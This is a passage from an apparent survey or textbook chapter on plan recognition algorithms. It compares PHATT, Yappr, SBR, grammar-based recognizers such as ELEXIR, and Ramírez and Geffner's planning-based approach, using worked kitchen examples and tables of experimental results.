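The program behind the 1999 examples was a theorem prover that its designers offered only as a proof of concept. Geib and Goldman later built a dedicated algorithm, PHATT (Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker), and described it in a 2009 journal article. *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries* (Mirsky, Galun and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works.

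PHATT first computes every way an action can begin a task. In the tea grammar from earlier, filling the kettle can begin tea, coffee or a hot-water bottle. Each possibility is a partial tree with the goal at the top, the observed action at the bottom and a *frontier* of steps still to come. For tea, the frontier is boiling the kettle, adding the bag and pouring.

When a new action arrives, PHATT takes each existing explanation and tries the action in two roles, as the next step of a plan already under way and as the start of a new one. Every possibility that fits becomes a separate copy of the explanation. If none fits, PHATT drops the explanation. Suppose the flatmate can now hear everything:

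| Action | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|
| fill-kettle | tea; coffee; bottle |
| boil-kettle | tea; coffee; bottle |
| add-bag | tea; tea and a second tea; coffee and tea; bottle and tea |
| pour-cup | tea |

Adding the bag can continue the tea already under way or begin a new one. PHATT has to keep all four explanations until the last action, which removes every explanation with two plans because none of them has both hot water and the right ingredient for the same cup.

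The number of explanations is small in this example, but it can grow quickly. If the woman fills the kettle three times before boiling it, each filling starts a new plan with three possible goals, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 explanations. When she boils the kettle, that action could belong to any of the three plans, which gives 81. In *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition* (2004), Geib counted the explanations that any complete recognizer must consider for libraries with different properties. In the worst case, the number grows exponentially with the number of observations. It is especially large when many different actions can begin a plan and when the same action appears in many places in the library. Better programming can reduce the computation needed for each explanation, but a complete recognizer still has to produce all of them.

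### Keeping only the frontier

PHATT spends much of its time copying trees. *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting* (Geib, Maraist and Goldman, 2008) points out that most of what PHATT copies is of no further use. New actions can attach only at the frontier, so the part of the tree above it doesn't affect what can happen next.

Their recognizer, Yappr (Yet Another Probabilistic Plan Recognizer), keeps the frontier and discards the rest. Before any observations arrive, it converts the library into rules. One such rule might be that a TEA plan beginning with fill-kettle leaves boil-kettle, add-bag and pour-cup to be done, in whatever order the library requires. Each observation then crosses a symbol off the frontier, replaces a symbol with the remaining steps of a subtask, or adds the frontier of a new plan. Yappr also keeps a list of the rules it has used.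 As Maraist, Geib and Goldman explain in *On plan recognition and parsing*, this makes it a compromise between goal and plan recognition, because it can report goals quickly and rebuild the full trees from the list on request.

Geib and colleagues compared the two programs on generated libraries with 100 goals. Each goal had a plan of nine actions, and every method had three steps. They varied only the ordering of the steps and ran both programs on 100 sequences for each ordering.

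| Ordering within each method | Yappr, mean time | PHATT, mean time |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed first step | 6.6 ms | 19.3 ms |
| Fully ordered | 7.4 ms | 40.7 ms |
| One fixed last step | 20.3 ms | 192.7 ms |
| No order | 15,728 ms | did not finish |

PHATT failed to finish the unordered cases even with several minutes for each. Yappr finished them all but took almost 16 seconds to process nine actions. It still has to generate as many explanations as PHATT, and there are a great many when the steps have no fixed order. A fixed first step helps because it leaves fewer ways for a plan to begin. A fixed last step does not limit how a plan can begin, so both programs keep explanations with several copies of the same goal until the final action rules them out.

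Geib and colleagues did not measure how long Yappr would take if the observer needed the full plans. Rebuilding a single tree takes little computation, but with very many explanations, the rebuilding could use up all the time Yappr saves. They also considered actors who do something the library does not contain. The designer can let every action count as a goal, so that Yappr always finds some explanation and keeps running, even though the observer does not learn what the actor is trying to do. An explanation made of many unrelated goals will have a low weight.

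### SBR and the price of waiting

*Fast and Complete Symbolic Plan Recognition* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2005) describes a recognizer, SBR, that lists explanations only when someone needs them. Before it begins, SBR lays out every plan in the library as one graph. When an action arrives, it finds the places in the graph where that action occurs and marks them and the tasks above them with the time. A place can be marked with time t only if it begins a plan or directly follows a step marked t − 1.

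In the kitchen, filling the kettle would put a 1 under tea, coffee and the hot-water bottle. Boiling it would put a 2 under all three, and adding the bag would put a 3 under tea. At any moment, the latest stamps show what the actor may be doing. To find out which complete histories are possible, SBR has to go back and connect the stamps into consistent paths. The quick answers from the latest stamps may therefore include possibilities that later observations have ruled out. SBR is also symbolic, meaning it returns the hypotheses that fit without weighing them.

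The stamping rule saves a great deal of work, but it makes the original SBR miss interleaved plans. If the actor starts one plan, takes a step of another and then returns to the first, the interruption breaks the chain of consecutive times. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka later extended SBR to handle interleaved plans.

Mirsky and colleagues wrote a common library format for PHATT and SBR and ran both on generated libraries. The baseline library was two levels deep, with five goals and 100 basic actions. Each task had two methods, and each method had three fully ordered steps. They then varied the depth from one to four, the number of methods per task from one to four, and the number of steps per method from two to five, averaging over 100 instances for each library.

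Depth had the largest effect on both programs, and the bounds that Mirsky and colleagues derive show why. An explanation can have up to as many points where PHATT might attach a new action as the number of steps per method raised to the power of the depth. With three steps per method, that is 3 points for a library one level deep and 81 for one four levels deep. The number of ways to begin a plan also grows exponentially with depth, as does the size of SBR's graph.

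SBR takes a long time to build its graph, but it can do this before the actor does anything, and it then processes observations about ten times as fast as PHATT. PHATT takes less time to start, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of observations. On the deepest library, SBR's preparation took so long that it would have taken less total time than PHATT only on a much longer sequence of observations. When SBR must return complete histories, its running time also grows exponentially, though more slowly than PHATT's.

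The comparison favors SBR more than it may appear to. Interleaved plans appeared in only 62 of 1,091 runs, and Mirsky and colleagues excluded those runs from the timings because the two programs would have given different answers. A fair comparison required this, but handling interleaved plans is one of the main reasons for PHATT's design. In the library with four methods per task, SBR missed explanations in 12% of instances. The timed libraries were also fully ordered, so the experiment doesn't show how the two would compare on the loosely ordered plans on which PHATT did so poorly in the Yappr tests.

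The gap was much larger with a library from real use, that of TinkerPlots, a program that teaches children statistics. This library is highly recursive, meaning that some tasks can contain instances of themselves. For a sequence of four actions, SBR returned two explanations, while PHATT returned 6,000 even with recursion limited to three levels. PHATT covered possibilities that SBR had not built into its graph, but it produced far more explanations than a teacher could realistically read.

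Mirsky and colleagues also found an easy way to speed up PHATT, which had been recomputing the ways an action can begin a task each time that action occurred. Storing them in a dictionary, an idea adapted from SBR, cut PHATT's running time by as much as 80% on complex libraries.

Mirsky and Gal had earlier combined the two approaches in SLIM, the recognizer from the baking example. When a baker takes out eggs, PHATT keeps a complete tree for every cake that might follow. SLIM records only that the eggs belong to a particular small step, joins such fragments when later actions connect them, and works out which cake they lead to only on request. The fragments are often enough to predict that the baker will want a whisk. SLIM was considerably faster than PHATT, though the computation it needs still grows exponentially.

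## Parsing actions with grammars

PHATT attaches each new action to a partly built tree, much as a parser attaches each new word to the structure of a sentence. Because of this similarity, some researchers have borrowed grammars and parsers from linguistics. They treat actions as words, subtasks as phrases, a goal as the start symbol from which the whole sentence derives, and the recognized plan as a parse tree.

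Here is a small grammar for the kitchen, with the same structure as an example in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020):

```
1  GOAL         → HEAT  FILL-BOTTLE
2  GOAL         → HEAT  MAKE-TEA
3  HEAT         → fill-kettle  boil-kettle
4  FILL-BOTTLE  → pour-bottle
5  MAKE-TEA     → add-bag  pour-cup
```

Suppose the flatmate hears the woman fill the kettle, boil it, add a bag and pour. A bottom-up parser looks for neighbouring symbols that match the right side of a rule and replaces them with the symbol on the left:

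```
fill-kettle  boil-kettle  add-bag  pour-cup
HEAT                      add-bag  pour-cup     by rule 3
HEAT                      MAKE-TEA              by rule 5
GOAL                                            by rule 2
```

The whole string reduces to the start symbol, so it is a valid plan. The steps, read from the bottom up, give the parse tree, and rule 2 at the top shows that the plan is to make tea. The only other string this grammar generates is fill-kettle, boil-kettle, pour-bottle. If the woman puts the bag in before the water boils, the parse fails.

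Marc Vilain used this correspondence in 1990 to study the complexity of Kautz's theory. Computer scientists already knew how long various kinds of grammar take to parse, so their results apply to any part of the theory that can be translated into one of those grammars. The kitchen grammar is *context-free*, meaning that each rule rewrites a single symbol regardless of the symbols around it. Standard parsers handle such grammars in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of words, whereas the number of groupings facing Kautz's observer could double with every action. But the translation works only for restricted libraries, because plans differ from sentences in ways that greatly affect parsing.

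### Where context-free grammars fit plans badly

A context-free rule fixes the order of its parts, so a plan whose n steps can be done in any order can need as many as n! rules. Laying five things on a table in any order can need up to 120 rules, and laying eight can need up to 40,320.

Linguists had met this problem in languages with free word order. In 1984 Stuart Shieber described parsing for ID/LP grammars, which list the parts of a phrase separately from any constraints on their order, as the earlier tea grammar does. This makes the grammar shorter, but the parser may still have to track a huge number of possible orders. Edward Barton proved in 1985 that parsing with ID/LP grammars is intractable in the worst case.

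Context-free grammars also have trouble with interleaved plans, because a phrase in such a grammar covers an unbroken run of words. People rarely interleave two sentences, but a parent may be doing the laundry, cleaning the house and watching the children all at once. The laundry steps are then scattered among the other actions, so they can't be parsed as a single phrase.

Geib and Steedman (2007) argue in *On Natural Language Processing and Plan Recognition* that even a single plan can be too complex for a context-free grammar. A bank robber has a mask and a gun in a duffel bag. Opening the bag makes both available, and the robber must put on the mask and pick up the gun before entering the bank. If one draws a line from each action to the later action that depends on it, the lines cross, whichever item the robber takes out first. In some Dutch sentences, the dependencies between nouns and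 verbs cross in the same way, and linguists use these sentences as evidence that human language is not context-free.

The robbery is weaker evidence than the Dutch sentences, because a context-free grammar could list both orders of these four actions. Listing fails only when there is no limit on how many dependencies can cross. Geib and Steedman's recommendation to use *mildly context-sensitive grammars* does not depend on this one example. Linguists had developed this class to allow some crossing while keeping parsing time polynomial in the length of the string. Geib and Steedman leave open whether plans ever need a stronger class. The best counterexample they could think of was an athlete whose training requires running a number of laps that is a power of two.

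### Rules whose probabilities depend on the situation

A probabilistic context-free grammar gives each rule a fixed probability, such as 0.9 for heating water in a kettle. Fixed probabilities work badly for modeling a driver on a highway, whose decision to pass depends on the speed of the car in front and the distance to the exit. *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition* (Pynadath and Wellman, 2013; first published in 2000) makes the probability of each rule a function p(q) of the current state q. In every state, the probabilities of the rules for expanding a given symbol add up to 1.

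The state includes things the observer can see, such as the positions and speeds of the cars, and three facts about the driver that the observer can't see: preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness. In a simplified version of the grammar, the rule Drive → Pass Drive means that the driver passes a car and then carries on driving. Its probability is low if the driver prefers to go slower than the car in front or is close to the intended exit, and higher if the driver is aggressive. Another rule expands Pass into a move to the left lane followed by a move back to the right. After each action x, a transition function π₁(q, x, q′) gives the probability that state q changes to state q′, and the choice of the next rule depends on the new state.

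Because the state affects the rules, an observed maneuver is also evidence about the driver. Suppose that one driver in five is aggressive, and that aggressive drivers behind a slow truck pass it with probability 0.6 and others with probability 0.2. If a car passes the truck, the probability that its driver is aggressive rises from 0.2 to about 0.43.

The full grammar also allows for a driver changing their mind, which Goldman and colleagues' 1999 model did not. A driver who wants to move left first waits for a safe gap, then shifts over about a meter at a time. If the car in front leaves the lane in the meantime, rules that end the maneuver become the most likely.

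An ordinary probabilistic grammar could in principle represent all this if each symbol recorded the states in which its part of the plan begins and ends. Doing so can make the grammar larger by a factor of |Q|^(m+1), where |Q| is the number of states and m is the length of the longest rule. The traffic model has about 6 × 10¹⁴ states and rules of up to three symbols, so the factor is about 10⁵⁹.

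Even with a grammar of manageable size, the usual parsing algorithms wouldn't suit the observer. They take a complete string and return the probability of a phrase or a tree. An observer on the highway needs an answer halfway through the maneuver, and may never get a complete string if some observations are missing. Pynadath and Wellman's observer also has to infer the actions from changing positions and speeds because it can't see them directly.

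They had earlier shown how to turn a grammar into a Bayesian network for answering questions about incomplete strings, but that network had to include every observation, so it would keep growing for as long as a car was in view. A *dynamic Bayesian network* avoids this by summarizing the past in a *belief state*, a set of probabilities that the observer updates at each step. For the traffic model, a standard belief state would need more than 10²⁵ entries, one for each combination of the state and the rules in use at every level of the plan.

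Pynadath and Wellman reduce this by using the fact that little can change from one step to the next. If a subplan is unfinished, the driver either continues its current step or moves on to the next, and the grammar determines which. If it is finished, the choice of a new rule depends only on the state and the symbol to be expanded. The observer can therefore keep a separate table for each level of the plan, indexed by the states that fit the latest observation. The number of entries grows with |R| · |P| · d · m, where |R| is the number of those states, |P| the number of rules and d the depth of the plan. In the traffic model, these values are 18, 37, 6 and 3, and their product is about 12,000.

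Each new observation leads to three computations:

1. **Explanation.** From the old belief state and π₁, the observer works out how probable each state consistent with the observation is. It then goes up through the levels of the plan, computing how probable the observed change would be under each subplan, and combines the results with its earlier beliefs. This gives the probabilities of what the driver was just doing.
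2. **Prediction.** At each level, the observer considers both the case in which the subplan has finished and the case in which it hasn't. For the first it applies the rule probabilities for the new state, and for the second it moves the subplan forward.
3. **Update.** The predictions, together with the probability that each subplan will end at the next step, become the new belief state.

One such cycle took one second on a Sun workstation for the traffic model, and less for an air combat model in which the observer could see the entire state. These experiments measured the recognizer's speed but not its accuracy.

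The method is fast because it restricts the plans and evidence it can handle. Each rule fixes the order of its steps, so steps that can happen in any order again need a rule for each arrangement. The actor can't do two things at once unless the designer builds the combination into the string. The observer also can't use direct evidence of a plan, such as a driver in a convoy announcing a lane change by radio. Even with these limits, the time for each cycle grows with the square of the number of possible hidden states, and that number grows exponentially as the designer adds hidden variables. Pynadath and Wellman also thought the model too weak for an opponent who reacts to the observer, as a fighter pilot would, even though air combat was one of their two test cases.

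### Letting the actions carry the plan

*Delaying Commitment in Plan Recognition Using Combinatory Categorial Grammars* (Geib, 2009) introduced a recognizer called ELEXIR (Engine for LEXicalized Intent Recognition). A *combinatory categorial grammar* (CCG) has almost no rules of its own. Its structure is in the *lexicon*, which assigns one or more categories to each action. A simple category is only a label. A complex category such as X\{Y, Z} means that the action produces X if Y and Z have already happened, in either order. X/{Y} means that the action produces X if Y happens later.

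A lexicon for the kitchen might be:

```
fill-kettle  :=  FILL
boil-kettle  :=  HEAT\{FILL}
add-bag      :=  BAG
add-coffee   :=  GRANULES
pour-cup     :=  TEA\{HEAT, BAG}   or   COFFEE\{HEAT, GRANULES}
pour-bottle  :=  BOTTLE\{HEAT}
```

With the sets in braces, the grammar does not need a separate rule for every order. ELEXIR also combines categories that are not next to each other, so it can follow interleaved plans.

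When an action arrives, ELEXIR tries each of its categories and checks whether everything to the right of a backslash is already in the explanation. If so, it removes those items and adds the result. It then looks for earlier categories that were waiting for this result, and keeps a copy of the explanation in which it combines them and another in which it doesn't, since the new action may belong to a plan that has yet to appear. Waiting categories come from forward slashes, and the kitchen lexicon has none, so there is only ever one explanation here:

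| Action | ELEXIR's explanation | Explanations PHATT keeps |
|---|---|---|
| fill-kettle | FILL | 3 |
| boil-kettle | HEAT | 3 |
| add-bag | HEAT, BAG | 4 |
| pour-cup | TEA | 1 |

PHATT commits to a goal at the first action, while ELEXIR records that the kettle is full and delays committing to a goal. When the kettle is filled three times, PHATT produces 27 explanations and ELEXIR produces one.

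In this lexicon, pouring is the *head* of the tea plan, the action whose category produces the goal. The designer could instead have chosen adding the bag or filling the kettle. In *Using Lexicalized Grammars and Headedness for Approximate Plan Recognition*, Geib compares the head to the verb of a verb phrase and suggests that threatening the teller is the natural head of a bank robbery. ELEXIR includes in its hypotheses only as much of a plan as the categories of the observed actions contain, so the position of the head determines when a goal first appears among them.

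The probability of an explanation is proportional to

P(c₁ | a₁) · … · P(cₙ | aₙ) · P(r₁) · … · P(rₘ),

where cᵢ is the category ELEXIR first assigned to action aᵢ, and r₁ to rₘ are the results of the m categories left at the end. Each leftover category counts as a goal in its own right. After the third action in the table, for example, ELEXIR's only explanation is that the woman wanted hot water for its own sake and, separately, a tea bag in a cup. It gives tea no probability at all until she pours.

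That is a serious drawback for an observer who wants to help or intervene. If someone picks up a bag and a gun and walks into a bank, a recognizer that uses threatening the teller as the head of the robbery plan treats these actions as three unrelated goals. Geib proposed adding a suspected goal to the explanation and measuring how much the explanation's probability changes. Suppose each of the three actions has a probability of 0.01 as a separate goal, and robbing a bank has a prior of 0.0001. Three separate goals contribute 0.01³, or one in a million, to the explanation's weight, while a single robbery that explains all three actions contributes one in ten thousand. The weight rises a hundredfold, which suggests a robbery. Selling the gun to someone inside the bank would also explain the actions, but its prior is so low that the weight might well fall. The method gives a score for comparing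 goals, but Geib had tried it only on small examples.

Missing observations are a problem too. If the flatmate doesn't hear the kettle boil, neither category for pouring a cup is available, and the 2009 algorithm returns no explanation. The designer can prevent this by giving every action a simple category as well, but ELEXIR would then treat the pouring as a goal in itself.

### How much the delay saves

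*Emperical Evaluation of Lexicalized Plan Recognition* (Geib, Petrick and Steedman, 2010) reprints the 2009 paper alongside a second set of experiments. In the first set, Geib generated lexicons for 100 plans with four steps at each of two levels, and timed ELEXIR on two interleaved plans at a time. Geib varied the head's position from the first step to the last and averaged the times over 500 runs for each position. With the head at the first step, ELEXIR commits as early as older recognizers do, so Geib used that setting as the baseline instead of running PHATT.

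Running times fell as the head moved later. When only the first step was fixed, nearly all of the saving came from moving the head off that step. When only the last step was fixed, running times did not improve until the head reached the end, because the earlier actions could occur in any order. The position of the head made no significant difference for completely unordered plans, the kind that PHATT had failed on and that had slowed Yappr.

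The second set of experiments tested ELEXIR on actions that can play several roles. Geib took 61 fully ordered plans of 25 steps each and made more and more of the steps share the same observable action. At an ambiguity of 0.5, each action had two categories on average. ELEXIR had one minute to recognize a single plan, and the table gives the number of successes in 50 runs.

| Position of the head | Ambiguity 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
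|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 50 | 42 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 50 | 45 | 43 | 40 | 36 | 17 |
| Last step | 50 | 49 | 40 | 39 | 29 | 26 |

Delay helps, but with two roles per action, almost half the runs still fail even when the head is at the end. People reuse the same few actions for many purposes, so real libraries could easily be more ambiguous than this. Putting the head at the end also means that ELEXIR identifies the goal only when the actor is about to achieve it.

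Repetition was easier to handle. In *Recognizing Plans with Loops Represented in a Lexicalized Grammar*, Geib and Goldman (2011) adapted methods from formal grammars so that the computation needed to recognize a loop grows only linearly with the number of times the actor repeats it.

### Learning the lexicon from examples

Writing a lexicon by hand takes at least as much work as writing any other plan library, since the designer also has to choose the heads. *Learning Combinatory Categorial Grammars for Plan Recognition* (Geib and Kantharaju, 2018) describes LEXlearn, a program that builds a lexicon from recorded plans, each labelled with the goal it achieved. At the start, every action has only a simple category.

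Suppose a recording shows someone load a package, drive and unload it, with delivery as the goal. LEXlearn generates possible categories for each action. Driving could be the head of the whole delivery, with loading before it and unloading after. It could also form a smaller subplan with only the loading or the unloading, or keep its simple category. Each of these four possibilities starts with a probability of 0.25. LEXlearn then parses the recording, raises the probabilities of categories used in successful parses and removes complex categories that fall below 0.0625. A new category can refer to at most two others. Without that limit, LEXlearn could store each recorded plan as a single long category, as in a lookup table.

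Geib and Kantharaju tested the learned lexicons in five domains, including planetary rovers and disaster relief. When they randomly removed up to 25% of the actions from the recordings, accuracy fell in most domains as they removed more. In two domains, logistics and satellites, they had copied every recording fifty times before splitting the data into training and test sets. The training data therefore almost certainly included the test plans, so those results are weak evidence of how well ELEXIR recognizes new plans.

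Recognition also came late:

| Domain | Share of the plan before ELEXIR settles on the goal | Average position of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 56.8% | 54.5% |
| Satellites | 82.0% | 65.8% |
| Logistics | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| Depots | 87.1% | 62.2% |
| Disaster relief | 93.8% | 95.1% |

Some of the plans were very short, so one extra action could add twenty percentage points. In three domains, though, ELEXIR recognized the goal almost as soon as the head appeared, so the delay came from where LEXlearn had put the head. LEXlearn does not favor early heads, and Geib and Kantharaju suggested adding such a preference. It also can't yet learn that steps may come in any order, although the ability to represent such plans was one of the main reasons for using CCGs.

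Learned lexicons can grow very large in complex domains, and listing every explanation then takes too long. In *Scaling up CCG-Based Plan Recognition via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Kantharaju, Ontanon and Geib instead search for good explanations, using random trials to decide which partial ones to extend. On microRTS, a small strategy game used for research testing, this method scaled better to large learned lexicons than earlier CCG recognizers.

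## Ramírez and Geffner's use of a planner in place of a library

Every recognizer described so far needs a stored description of plans, whether a designer writes it or a program such as LEXlearn builds it from recordings. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced that description with a domain model and a planner. Their observer still needs a list of candidate goals, but it works out how to achieve them by planning from the actor's starting point.

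A goal explains the observations if at least one optimal plan for it contains them in order, with or without other actions in between. For example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a contains the sequence b, d, a but not b, d, c. The goals that explain the observations make up the *optimal goal set*. Ramírez and Geffner chose optimal plans because these are the plans a perfectly rational actor might follow.

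### Turning observations into goals

A classical planner takes an initial state and a goal as input, but not observations. Ramírez and Geffner therefore rewrite the problem so that the observations become part of the goal. For each observed action, they add a new fact and a copy of the action. The copy does everything the original does and also makes the new fact true. From the second observation on, each copy also has the previous observation's new fact as a precondition.

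The flatmate in the kitchen heard a kettle filling and, later, water going into a cup. His domain model gains two facts, heard-1 and heard-2, and two actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fill-kettle (copy) | none | kettle-full, heard-1 | none | 1 |
| pour-cup (copy) | water-hot, heard-1 | cup-full, heard-2 | water-hot | 1 |

The goal for tea is now to make bag-in-cup, cup-full, heard-1 and heard-2 true. Only the copies can add the last two facts, and only in the right order. The original actions stay in the model, so a plan can still include things he didn't hear. (If he hears the same action twice, each observation gets its own copy.)

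The test for a goal G is then

c\*(G) = c\*(G + O),

where c\*(G) is the optimal cost of the goal alone and c\*(G + O) is the optimal cost of the goal together with the new facts. Any plan for the extended goal also achieves G, so the right side can never be the smaller one. If the two are equal, the cheapest plan that fits the observations is also an optimal plan for G. If the right side is larger, every plan that fits the observations costs more than the goal requires.

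| Goal | Optimal cost | Optimal cost with observations | In the optimal goal set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Coffee | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Hot-water bottle | 3 | 5 | no |

Only cost counts against the bottle here, since the planner does find a plan for it that fits both sounds.

The earlier example with the rooms, in which the observer sees moves from A to B and from F to G, works the same way. The copy of the move from A to B adds a fact that the copy of the move from F to G requires, so a plan has to make the two moves in that order. The planner can add both facts at no extra cost for I and K but not for C, so the observer is left with I and K and cannot rank them.

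Small changes to the model allow for other kinds of evidence. If the observer sees that a fact is true rather than seeing an action, the designer can add a dummy action that requires and produces that fact, and treat the dummy as observed. If the order of two observations is unknown, the designer leaves out the precondition that links them. If the observer would certainly have noticed an action but didn't, the designer can delete it from the model. For a flatmate who always hears the coffee jar and hasn't heard it, deleting add-coffee would leave tea as the only possible drink. This is a crude use of negative evidence, because it works only when the observer is certain to notice the action. If he hears the lid half the time, as in the earlier calculation, deleting the action would be wrong, and keeping it would ignore what he didn't hear.

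A domain model also helps when an actor pursues several goals at once. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), argue that a library often doesn't show when plans for separate goals can be combined. Suppose the woman wants both tea and a hot-water bottle. She can fill the kettle once and boil it twice, which takes six actions. The tea library includes a separate filling in each plan, so one of the seven expected actions would appear to be missing. A planner finds the six-action plan by itself if the designer has listed "tea and a hot-water bottle" among the candidate goals.

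### Exact and approximate versions

To compute the optimal goal set exactly, Ramírez and Geffner used HSP\*, a planner that guarantees optimal plans. For each goal G, HSP\* first finds c\*(G) in the original domain, then looks for a plan for the extended goal that costs no more than that. At each state it reaches, it adds the cost so far to a lower bound on the remaining cost, and abandons the state if the sum exceeds c\*(G). It therefore doesn't need to compute the optimal cost of the extended goal for the goals it rejects.

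Optimal planning is slow, so they also tried two approximations. One modifies FF, a planner that quickly finds good plans but doesn't guarantee the best. The modified version builds one plan for each goal and, when several options look equally good, takes the one that accounts for more of the observations. The recognizer keeps the goals whose plans account for the most. The other approximation does no search. It builds a *relaxed plan* for each goal, which is a plan for a simplified problem where actions never delete facts (in the kitchen, water would stay hot after she poured it). It then counts observations in the same way. Both would give the flatmate the right answer, since the plans for tea and coffee account for two sounds and the plan for the bottle accounts for one.

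The approximations can skip an observation that doesn't fit, and they always keep the goals with the highest count, so they can return an answer when the exact test rejects every goal.

In one small example, the actor has six lettered blocks in a stack and is building a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray" from top to bottom. The observer sees it lift T off A, lift R off E, and later pick T up from the table. Only "tray" has T at the top, so the actor would have no reason to pick T up again for the other two words. The exact test and the FF version both return "tray". The relaxed-plan version can't exclude any of the three words.

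Ramírez and Geffner then ran all three versions on 2,447 problems in four domains. For each problem they chose a hidden goal, computed an optimal plan for it and showed the recognizer between 10% and 100% of the actions. These are the averages when it saw 30%:

| Domain | Candidate goals | Goals left by exact test | Exact, time | FF, time | FF, agreement | Relaxed plan, time | Relaxed plan, agreement |
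|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling with blocks | 20.3 | 3.71 | 1,247 s | 24.25 s | 58.6% | 0.34 s | 73.6% |
| Navigation | 11.3 | 1.25 | 2,120 s | 0.94 s | 100% | 0.55 s | 100% |
| Navigation with keys | 6.5 | 1.23 | 131 s | 1.22 s | 96.5% | 0.10 s | 97.7% |
| Package delivery | 10.0 | 1.27 | 1,854 s | 0.53 s | 85.7% | 0.26 s | 88.9% |

Agreement is the number of goals that the approximate and exact sets share, divided by the number in either. The exact version took about 35 minutes for an average navigation problem, which is far too long for an observer who has to respond to the actor. The relaxed plans agreed with the exact set at least as closely as FF did in all four domains at this level, even though they involve no search and had failed on the three-word example.

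The spelling problems were the hardest because many words share letters. With 10% of the actions, or about one action, the exact test left half of the 20 words as possible goals. Even with the complete plan, it left 1.24 words on average.

These results show how quickly the programs compute the optimal goal set and how close the approximations come to it, but not how well the method would recognize a real person's goal. Every hidden plan was optimal, so the exact test could never reject the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner also didn't run a library-based recognizer on the same problems. Meneguzzi and Pereira found in 2021 that most approaches still used variations of Ramírez and Geffner's dataset. Its domains come from planning competitions meant to challenge planners, and they may not resemble situations in which anyone needs to recognize a goal.

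### Compiling a library into a planning problem

In June 2009, Ramírez and Geffner also wrote a companion paper, which they didn't post until 2016. In it they turn a plan library into a STRIPS problem, so that the same planner can be used in place of the library.

The states of the compiled problem describe a stack of tasks rather than kettles and cups. Its facts record which task or method has started at each level, which has finished, and which level is on top. To make tea, the planner starts TEA at level 0, the tea method at level 1, HEAT at level 2 and the kettle method at level 3. It must then fill the kettle before boiling it, because the library's ordering constraints have become preconditions. Once both steps have finished, the planner closes the kettle method and HEAT and returns to the tea method, where it can add the bag. The goal is to finish TEA with the stack back at level 0.

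Ramírez and Geffner then add the observations as before. They set the cost of every action to zero, because a library contains only plans its designer considers acceptable and none should be ruled out for being long. With zero costs every plan is optimal, so the test is only whether a plan for the extended goal exists.

The stack needs a maximum depth, N. If no task in the library can contain another instance of itself, the designer can set N to the depth of the library without excluding any plans. Context-free grammars for language are usually recursive, so N excludes any derivation that goes deeper. Subject to this limit, Ramírez and Geffner proved that a goal has a library plan that fits the observations if and only if the compiled problem has a solution. In this sense, recognition with a library is a special case of recognition with a planner.

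They tested the idea with an unmodified copy of FF:

| Library or grammar | Size after compilation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four libraries for simulated soccer teams | not reported | 0.08 to 0.2 s per sequence |
| Toy English grammar | about 800 actions | 0.31 to 0.44 s per sentence |
| Larger English grammar | over 10,000 actions | about 4.5 minutes, or no answer within 10 |
| ATIS-3, a benchmark for parsers | over 300,000 actions, about 2 GB | not attempted |

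The soccer library for a frontal attack shares many steps with the one for a flank attack. The planner FF found a plan for "run forward, kick" and quickly showed that no library accounted for five kicks in a row.

The toy grammar shows that a planner can fill gaps, which is a real benefit of the approach. FF added a verb to "Jack my cookie", which has none, and a subject to "ran the boy under the hill". An observer with missing observations needs this ability, and a standard parser would have to be modified to provide it.

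In the same test, FF found no plan for "the boy under the hill with my cookie ran", and Ramírez and Geffner list the sentence as one that no plan accounts for. But their grammar does generate it, because a noun phrase can take any number of prepositional phrases and "ran" is a complete verb phrase. The derivation appears to need level 11 of the stack, and they had set the depth limit at 10, which would explain why FF found no plan.

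On the larger grammar, FF took an average of 266.5 seconds to parse complete sentences, apart from "why did you take the book", which it failed to parse in ten minutes. It also ran out of time on word sequences that weren't English, where it would have had to rule out every possible derivation. This matters for recognition because an observer has to reject wrong goals as well as accept the right one. ATIS-3, with over 3,000 rules, produced such a large planning problem that the experiments used the smaller grammar instead.

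The theorem therefore shows that a planner can express what a library expresses, but it gives little indication of which program will be faster. Parsing a context-free grammar takes polynomial time, while planning is NP-hard, so the translation turns an easier problem into a harder one. Ramírez and Geffner reply that planners solve many problems quickly despite this worst case, and that parsing natural language with realistic constraints is intractable too. Both points are fair, but Ramírez and Geffner's own timings on the larger grammar are a practical reason to keep using parsers.

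The theorem also covers less than the best library recognizers do. The compiled problem can establish only that a plan exists. It can't represent the rule probabilities that PHATT uses to weigh explanations, and with all costs set to zero, it can't rank goals by cost either. The problem's stack also forces the planner to finish one subtask before starting the next, so it can't handle interleaved plans. Geffner (2011), in *Planning and Plan Recognition*, later listed compilation as one of three ways to recognize hierarchical tasks, alongside parsing and specialized algorithms.

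Later work on translating hierarchies suggests that some of the slowness came from the encoding used. Behnke, Pollitt and colleagues (2022), in *Making Translations to Classical Planning Competitive with Other HTN Planners*, faced a similar choice of bound. A planner given too low a bound finds no solution and has to start again with a higher one, while too high a bound makes the problem larger and may make it harder to solve. They matched the performance of planners built specially for HTNs by simplifying the hierarchy before translating it and by improving the translation. *Translating HTNs to PDDL* (2009), by Alford, Kuter and Nau, found that even small and incomplete amounts of hierarchical knowledge made FF faster by several orders of magnitude. Both papers tested planners that were looking for a plan to carry out, so neither result measures how well a translated library supports recognition.

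### The price of doing without stored plans

The designer of a planner-based recognizer doesn't have to foresee the ways people will do things, such as putting the tea bag in last. Fixing the preconditions of one action also fixes every plan that uses it, whereas in a library the designer might have to find and change many methods.

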